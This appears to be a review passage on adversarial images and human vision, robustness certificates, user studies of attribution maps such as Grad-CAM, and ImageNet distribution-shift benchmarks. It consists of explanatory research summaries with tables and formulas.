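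Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. In a reply, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often people matched it on average:

| Pictures and alternatives | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, one random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
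| Fooling patterns, the network's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 pictures per label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated views of altered objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

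The two measures differ most when there are many labels. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as "above chance". The original analysis also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network under this rule. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half the pictures or more.

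Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or shape. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. The network had labelled one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, a volcano, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had been over 99% confident in its labels when choosing from all 1,000 categories.

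The team chose the competing labels by eye to be difficult, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is the true level of agreement. In a forced choice, people pick the best fit among the labels offered, so the result depends on the alternatives. It also depends on the pictures. When the team made new static-like patterns to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, people did no better than chance, and no single pattern produced agreement significantly above chance.

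Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The people who chose "bagel" for the blob may not have believed that it showed a bagel, and the network had no way to express the difference. The experiments therefore show that people can see some of the features behind a network's odd answers, but not that people make the same mistakes. Most of the patterns also have no true ImageNet category, so they cannot be used to test whether attacks on photographs preserve the label.

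### Budgets at which the object changes

Larger changes can alter what people see if they are generated using the right network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, then showed the resulting pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. People chose among nine categories, including dog, bird, fish and insect. The main comparison used an ℓ2 budget of 30, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20/255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

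Adversarial patterns from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With patterns from a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget did not have this effect. Results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

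Gaziv and colleagues interpret the result as a weakness in human vision, with "wormholes" that lead from almost any picture to a nearby one that people see quite differently. Another reading is that the altered picture really does show something else. In one version of the experiment, the team started from random noise, and people chose the target 70% of the time. The noise contained no original animal to disguise, so the changes must have added enough of the target animal for people to pick it out, though the results for some categories were unconvincing. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the true category of such a picture is hard to define, because the only available standard is what people say they see.

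Researchers can test robustness without deciding which interpretation is correct. Under either one, counting every changed answer as an error at an ℓ2 budget of 30 would penalise classifiers for giving the same answers as people.

The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is much less likely to change what people see. With the most effective network, Gaziv and colleagues needed an ℓ2 budget of about 9 before people chose the target category 10% of the time. On images of this size, a change within 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1, so their method would have led people to the target less than 10% of the time. Other changes within 4/255 might have a larger effect, because the networks are imperfect guides to human vision. People typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network needed for the same disruption.

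### Changes that a classifier ignores

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the object has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this with an ImageNet network that can run backwards. It converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers, of which 1,000 are the logits and the rest don't affect the answer. The team combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. This network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18. A gradient-based search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

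Those changes had no size limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such failures within a budget, which means finding a picture x* such that

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) = f(x), although people give x* and x different labels

A 2020 study used MNIST because only classifiers for simple digits could withstand large changes at the time. For each original image, a program searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

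The team tested these pictures on a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. On the program's 100 pictures, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with its certificate, but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even for pictures that had become different digits.

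Adversarial training made this problem worse. When the program's pictures changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. Networks trained at smaller budgets also made this error more often than the undefended one.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues give examples instead of an experiment. In one photograph, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the first change and ignore the second, so no rule based on the ℓ2 norm alone can be right at that size. The problem is greatest for small objects. If replacing an object changes its colour values by a typical 0.3, an object w pixels wide and high can be swapped with a change of norm

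0.3 × √(3w²) ≈ 0.52w

A norm of 19 is therefore enough to replace an object about 37 pixels wide. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 prevents this because it limits how much each pixel value can change. At 16/255, though, a cat can be made to look like a shower-curtain print.

A better measure of distance would help, but no one can build a perfect one yet. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the recognition task itself, because a perfect measure would place every picture of a goldfinch closer to all other goldfinches than to anything else, and likewise for every category. Anyone could then classify a new picture perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

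### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

A classifier that is robust near ordinary photographs may still categorize other kinds of pictures differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tests this with "controversial stimuli", pictures built to make two classifiers give opposite answers. The team used four classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

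To make a picture, the team assigned category A to one classifier f and category B to another, g. A search program then adjusted the 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, to minimise

−ln f(A | x) − ln g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to A. The sum is near zero only if f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. The search needs only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking cannot disturb it. Searching through BigGAN also keeps the results somewhat like photographs. In earlier work, searches that changed pixels directly had often produced unrecognisable pictures when both classifiers were robust.

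The eight categories were four animals, such as lion and golden retriever, and four vehicles, such as race car and container ship. They form 56 ordered pairs, and the four classifiers form six pairs. Each combination of a classifier pair and an ordered category pair had three pictures, which makes 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, so every picture got ten judgements. They had unlimited time, chose between the two categories the classifiers had given, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

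| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on pictures made with it | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, on pictures made with it | 50.8% |
| Swin-L, on pictures made with it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16, on pictures made with it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The way the pictures were selected forced the classifiers' average to be 50%, the same as random guessing. On every picture, one classifier's output is A and the other's is B, so exactly one of them matches the person's choice. The four figures do average 50.0%, and four excellent classifiers would have had the same average.

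The design allowed one classifier to do better than the others. If people had consistently agreed with Swin-L, for instance, its score would have been high and the other classifiers' scores low. The team simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement between them, and that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real participants, no classifier came close to that score. Within each pair of classifiers, people's choices split no more unevenly than 42.1% to 57.9%, and no split differed significantly from half and half. Each of the four classifiers thus has errors of its own that people do not share, and the search could find them.

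On the clearest pictures, where all ten people agreed, the classifiers still scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. By the same arithmetic, their average on these pictures also had to be about 50%, so the scores show only that no single classifier was much closer to people than the others.

This constraint doesn't apply to classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. The team tested 17 of these from RobustBench, and on average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifiers' margin above chance was a little over half that of people. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%.

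This is the stronger evidence that robust classifiers differ from people, although the size of the gap depends on the pictures. The search selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, and many of the 17 classifiers have architectures similar to the original four, so they may share some of the errors the search found. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack, but 17 are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it did not test whether adversarial training makes a classifier more or less like people. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that it makes some of a classifier's sensitivities more like people's, since only the robust networks produced image changes that people noticed. A classifier can share those sensitivities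 and still place many of its category boundaries in different places than people do.

Familiar categories make the disagreements easier to interpret, because nobody needs special training to tell a lion from a race car. The two-way choice is a limitation, because some of the generated forms are hard to describe and a person who saw neither a lion nor a race car still had to pick one. People were not just guessing, though. When they said they were certain, the majority choice among the other participants matched theirs about 93% of the time.

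## Experiments with people who use explanations

An attribution map can do well in automatic tests and still be of no use to the person looking at it. To find out whether maps help, researchers give people a task and compare results with and without them. Different tasks measure different benefits:

- *Predicting the classifier's answer* to a new picture tests whether people have learned a rule that the classifier follows, good or bad.
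- *Accepting or rejecting an answer* tests whether people can spot errors. Someone who recognises the object can do this without understanding the classifier.
- *Choosing the better of two classifiers* tests whether maps reveal differences in quality that the answers hide.
- *Finding a spurious cue* tests whether people notice that a classifier relies on the wrong thing, such as the snow behind a wolf.

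Asking people which maps they prefer or trust measures plausibility, not any of these. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared Grad-CAM maps from a new network and an ordinary one, and chose the new network's maps in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how sufficient and trustworthy gradient maps seemed.

### Telling categories and networks apart

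In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tested their method on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs. In the first experiment, 43 online workers saw a map for one of the two categories in a picture and had to say which category the map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, compared with 50% for guessing. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people much the same question. The task shows whether a map separates two categories, but not whether it marks the evidence the classifier used.

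In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only pictures that both networks classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers mean a preference for VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The experiment had no group without maps, but such a group would have averaged about zero because the two networks gave identical answers and appeared in random order, so the maps did help people pick the better network. But the experiment used only one pair of networks, so the workers may simply have preferred the tidier-looking maps. Guided backpropagation's high score is consistent with this, since its maps depend little on what a network has learned.

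### Spotting errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay participants a more practical task. Each person saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's answer and confidence score, and had to accept or reject the answer. A control group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the region that best supports the answer
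- a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted category

Half the participants worked on ImageNet as a whole and half on its dog breeds. For both groups, a third of the 450 photographs were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third were adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

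| Shown with the answer | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM maps, and results for the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either EP or similar photographs than with confidence scores alone. All the dog groups scored lower than the roughly 67% that someone would have scored by rejecting every one of the classifier's answers.

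In normal use, far fewer than two thirds of the answers are wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unaltered photographs by how often each kind occurs in the validation set. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts any answer above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and the best group with maps reached 88.77%. All three kinds of map put people roughly 6 to 8 points above the rule. This is a substantial benefit, but not all of it came from explaining the classifier, because one kind of map did not depend on the classifier.

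With the same weighting, similar photographs went from harmful to helpful on dogs. People who saw them reached 82.88%, against 81.14% for the confidence rule, while every other group fell below the rule. A greater willingness to accept answers could explain this reversal. If a share c of the classifier's answers is right, and people accept a share a of the right answers and reject a share r of the wrong ones, then

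accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × r

Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct answers that people accept by 5 points and lowers the share of wrong answers that they reject by 5 points. Their accuracy then falls by 1.7 points if a third of the classifier's answers are correct, but rises by 3 points if 80% are. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the explanations made people accept more answers. An explanation can therefore look helpful with a good classifier just because it makes people more trusting.

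In a separate test with 11 machine-learning researchers, similar photographs also scored higher than Grad-CAM, 76.7% to 68.0%. With so few people, the margin of error for the difference is at least ten percentage points.

### How familiarity cuts both ways

On ImageNet as a whole, people often made the right decision even when the map missed the object, because they could recognize what was in the photograph themselves. Most people could not do this with dog breeds, and a map that covers much of a dog's body doesn't help someone who doesn't know which features distinguish the breed.

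With adversarial photographs, too, explanations worked better on ImageNet as a whole than on dogs. Across ImageNet, people shown similar photographs correctly rejected 75.07% of the classifier's wrong answers, about four percentage points more than with confidence scores alone. Explanation maps did no harm. On adversarial photographs of dogs, every explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong breed.

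Heatmaps may be most useful to someone who can judge the highlighted region but might not have found it alone. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study of factory inspectors, who know what a sound circuit board looks like but have to find one bad part among many. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faulty and sound items, from 88.6% to 96.3%. The share of defects they found rose from 82.0% to 93.0%, without slowing them down.

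Experimenters also have to keep participants' familiarity with the labels from distorting the results. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to name the objects in ImageNet photographs from the regions highlighted by a map, which tests the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Most of the official labels were too specialised for lay people, so the study used broader ones instead.

### Judging maps without category names

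In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the category names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, using ImageNet and photographs of 200 bird species. A group given neither names nor explanations would have had to guess, so the team used random guessing as the baseline.

In one task, people saw the explanation for a single answer and judged whether the answer was right. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones. With BagNet, the figures were 66.0% and 64.4%, so people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. BagNet's maps are exact, so even a perfectly faithful map may not help people spot an error.

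Kim and colleagues call this readiness to believe wrong answers confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already assumes. Everyone in their study saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that the maps caused the bias. Nguyen and colleagues did include a group that saw no explanation. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies and cites several in which maps made people agree with a classifier more often without making them more accurate.

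In the other task, people compared maps for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right. Guessing gives 25%.

| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right answer when the classifier was right | 51.2% | 71.2% |
| Found the right answer when the classifier was wrong | 30.0% | 26.4% |
| Found the classifier's own answer when it was wrong | 35.6% | 53.6% |

The maps gave people some idea of which answer the classifier preferred, but almost none of whether that answer was wrong. People still valued explanations, and said they would switch to a classifier without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate, with the larger margin for high-risk uses.

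### Learning to predict the classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps teach people a rule they can apply to new pictures. The 1,150 participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers to seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Only the study pictures came with maps, so a map could not give away the answer during the test. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any map at all made people pay more attention.

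There were three tasks, with about 30 people in each group. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it separated two plant families by their leaves, which people could not do by shape alone. The third used a ResNet-50 and two ImageNet categories it often confused, kit fox and red fox. Half of the classifier's answers in the husky and fox tasks were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

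| Shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did the same for leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

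Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. The cue is obvious if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour. To check this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked, using a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The regions were most alike in the fox task, and across all the tasks and methods, maps were less useful when the regions were more alike.

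This supports the explanation but does not establish it. Methods tested on the same task share the same pictures, so the correlation depends largely on three tasks that also differ in other ways. The classifier may have confused the foxes for many unrelated reasons, leaving no simple rule to learn from 15 pictures. People without maps improved from 70.1% to 78.6% on leaves but did not improve on foxes, which fits this alternative. Müller also suggests that the maps may have looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. A better test would keep the fox pictures and add information about the feature itself. The result covers only one pair of ImageNet categories, chosen because the classifier kept confusing them.

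### Where maps help most

In Müller's review, 47 studies compared showing people maps with showing them no explanation. Of these, 55% found some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some null result. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies had different results in different conditions. Only about half of all the studies in the review reported statistical tests.

Explanations helped people most consistently when they were looking for spurious cues. With maps, people were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, though they did not reject it outright. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a network they trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, which classified 82% of new pictures correctly. Grad-CAM maps showed that it used faces and hair. The team then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With more female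 doctors and male nurses in the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The team could have found the imbalance without maps by counting the men and women in each group, but the maps gave them a reason to check gender.

In one study in the review, maps helped people find spurious cues but not mislabelled training data or random weights. In those last two cases, people looked at the classifier's answers and ignored the maps. Interviews showed that some AI developers stopped looking for other faults once they had found one.

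Maps also helped people learn difficult categories. People classified new pictures more accurately if a map had accompanied the feedback during training. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify everyday objects, and in medical imaging, maps usually did not help specialists.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues found no positive relationship between how useful explanation methods were to people and their deletion scores. If anything, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident people were in the answer.

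Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation scores with how often people made the right decision. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for EP on ImageNet and for both methods on dogs. These figures probably understate the true relationship, because on average only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of explanation, so their measured accuracy on any one photograph depended largely on chance.

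Comparisons between methods also have a more basic weakness, because the maps differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by constructing the explanations themselves. Their 200 participants learned to predict the outputs of a simulated classifier of line graphs, using explanations that highlighted regions with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the true evidence. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did well, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong rule afterwards.

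A large loss of faithfulness can therefore make an explanation less useful, but small differences in a faithfulness score may not matter to users. The graphs contained no familiar objects for people to rely on, so the thresholds may be different for photographs. Baer and colleagues also summarise an ImageNet study by Kares and colleagues, in which the best of three methods depended on whether they were judged by people's ratings, people's performance or automatic metrics.

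Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants because the models cost less. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a classifier's answers without using the explanation. People who recognise the object can do the same.

### Examples, concepts and words

In Müller's review, 25 studies compared plain maps with extended maps or other kinds of explanation, and the plain maps did worse in 76% of them. This figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives, since about half of the publications in the review evaluated a new technique of their own.

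Not all example-based explanations do well. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two networks that justify an answer by matching parts of a photograph to stored pieces of training pictures. When the networks classified a bird correctly, people identified the answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% for Grad-CAM. ProtoTree's similarity scores correlated at only 0.06 with people's own ratings, so parts that the network scored as similar often did not look alike to people. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the experiment asked people to make fine distinctions about a vague notion and hid numbers that such networks use.

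Concepts and words could supply the "what" that Colin and colleagues found missing from maps, but recent studies mostly haven't tested whether they do. In *ConEx* (2026), people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe it in a word or two, which tests whether the concept is understandable. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* adds text written by a multimodal language model to heatmaps and measures how well people feel they understand the system and how much they trust it. Fluent text could raise both ratings without improving people's decisions.

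### Training networks on human importance maps

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected maps of the regions that people find useful for recognising objects. In their online game, ClickMe, a player marked the most informative parts of an ImageNet photograph with a brush while a network tried to recognise the object from those parts alone. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs.

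The team tested the maps on 120 other people, who had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. People reached their best performance once they could see 6% of the pixels, chosen using ClickMe maps. When the pixels were chosen using maps of visually striking areas, people needed to see the whole picture to do as well.

Training a network to attend to the same regions as people lowered its top-1 error from 53.9% to 49.3%. Both error rates were high because the network learned from only part of ImageNet. Its agreement with human maps rose from 64% to 89% of the level of agreement between people. Rough boxes around the objects helped less than the maps, so the detail in the maps mattered.

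*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient maps from 84 ImageNet networks with people's ClickMe maps. The best-matching network reached 38% of the level of agreement between people. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match tended to worsen as accuracy rose, and the most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% top-1 accuracy, reached only 22%. Only half of the networks did better than a single average ClickMe map used for every photograph. However, gradient maps are noisy, so a low match does not prove that a network relies on different features from those people use.

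Fel and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the gradient map g and the human map h:

loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁺‖

Here i runs over several levels of blur, and the plus sign means that only above-average importance counts. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and top-1 accuracy improved by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved, but training them the same way without human maps only matched their published accuracy.

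Training on human maps therefore seems to improve the classifier. The higher agreement with those maps is less informative, because the network was trained directly to increase it. Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce misleading maps, so a network could also learn to produce gradients that resemble human maps without relying on the same evidence as people.

One result suggests that retraining really changed the networks. Fel and colleagues had 199 people decide quickly whether partly hidden pictures showed animals, and gave the networks the same pictures. As more of the important regions became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a way that was more like people's, although its training didn't require this.

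Similar behaviour doesn't show that a network uses the same cues as people. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people would find a picture. The predictions were good, but attribution maps did not show which cues people had used. Fel and colleagues also did not test whether the new maps help anyone predict the classifier's output or spot its errors.

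## Tests with new photographs, physical objects and deployed systems

Nearly every accuracy figure for ImageNet classifiers comes from the same 50,000 validation photographs. To test how well these figures hold under other conditions, researchers have collected new photographs, visibly altered pictures, printed adversarial objects, and attacked larger systems that contain an image network.

### New photographs in the old categories

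Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the construction of the validation set as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, gave workers on Mechanical Turk the original task, and kept 10,000 photographs, ten per category. On this set, ImageNet-V2, classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The new scores lay close to a straight line:

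new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The most accurate classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the line gives 71.8%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers lost accuracy on the new photographs because these were slightly harder. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one percentage point of the loss. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had fitted their classifiers to the original validation photographs by spending years choosing designs by their validation scores. The newest classifiers should then have lost the most accuracy, since they were the product of more of those choices, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

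Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the extra difficulty to a statistical bias. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows the labelled object. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so luck affected the measured share. Flickr's search results also contain more poor pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture with nine votes out of ten is therefore more likely to be a mediocre one that got lucky. In a simplified model of this effect, with n workers per picture, a share

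(α + β) / (n + α + β)

of the new set is no better than the raw search results, where α and β describe how quality varies among them. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, that share is 4/14, or 29%.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy. This fits fairly well with the test by Shankar and colleagues, in which classifiers lost accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but trained people lost hardly any. Classifiers seem to have a weakness here that people lack, but it is much smaller than the original drop suggested.

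For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random, so that a classifier cannot rely on a kitchen to recognise a teapot. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Leading classifiers' performance dropped by 40% to 45% on those 113. Every picture has a red border one pixel wide so that anyone can spot copies of the test in training data. Testers must remove this border before they run a classifier on the pictures.

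ImageNet-C alters the validation photographs with noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and compression. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace the photographs with renditions and drawings. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so accuracy on it rises unevenly with accuracy on ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers weaker than a ResNet-50 did little better than guess on ImageNet-A. Among stronger classifiers, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A rise from 10% to 50% on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect only an ordinary improvement of five points or less on ImageNet.

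### How far accuracy has recovered

Much of the lost accuracy has come back, mainly in models that learn from billions of web pictures with captions. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes one such model, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the categories, without training on ImageNet's labels. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. *DINOv3* (2025) reports what happens when the same model gets a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels:

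| Test set | What is different | Categories | Zero-shot | With a layer trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | – | 1,000 | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs | 1,000 | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 1,000 | 76.5% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions | 200 | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 | 92.6% | 89.0% |
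| ObjectNet | Random poses, backgrounds and viewpoints | 113 | 88.2% | 80.2% |

Training on ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on photographs collected the way ImageNet's were and lowered it on all other images tested. The two columns come from different teams, whose test procedures may account for part of the difference. But the pattern makes sense if training on ImageNet's photographs leads models to rely on cues that help only on ImageNet, such as an object being in its usual place.

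The tests on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet used 113 or 200 categories, so the model had fewer wrong answers to choose from. Its high scores therefore do not mean that these pictures are now easier than ordinary photographs. When *Perception Encoder* tested the model on all 313 ObjectNet categories, its accuracy was 79.0%.

Whether a test involves a distribution shift also depends on the model's training data. Drawings are new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of captioned drawings, so a web-trained model that recognises a sketched lion may have learned from sketched lions. That ability is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of image. Size and web data are also not enough to ensure high scores. DINOv3 and Web-DINO are the same size and both learn from images without captions, but DINOv3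 scores 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 79.0% on ObjectNet, while Web-DINO scores 75.6% and 69.7%.

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy has become a poor guide to accuracy on the harder sets. In a comparison of medium-sized models in *IronViT* (2026), a smaller version of the Perception Encoder scored 83.6% on ImageNet and 90.2% on ImageNet-A, while IronViT scored 83.3% and 82.0%. Captions seem to help under large shifts. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the smaller Perception Encoder's features with 16 ImageNet photographs per category. It averaged 82.8% on four shifted sets, and adding DINOv3's features lowered the average to 81.8%.

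### Whether altered pictures can stand in for new ones

Collecting new photographs is slow, and altering old ones takes seconds. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. To allow for differences in general accuracy, they used effective robustness, the measure that Guo later applied to ImageNet-Hard. They fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary classifiers and measured how far each model f lay above it:

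effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. For example, on the straight line that Recht and colleagues found, 80% accuracy on ImageNet corresponds to 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. A classifier that gets 80% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNet-V2 therefore has an effective robustness of 1.4 points.

Models that withstood artificial changes unusually well were hardly more likely to do unusually well on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for PGD attacks. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no benefit on new photographs. The main exception was training on much more varied data, but even the best of those models lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with an expected 8.6.

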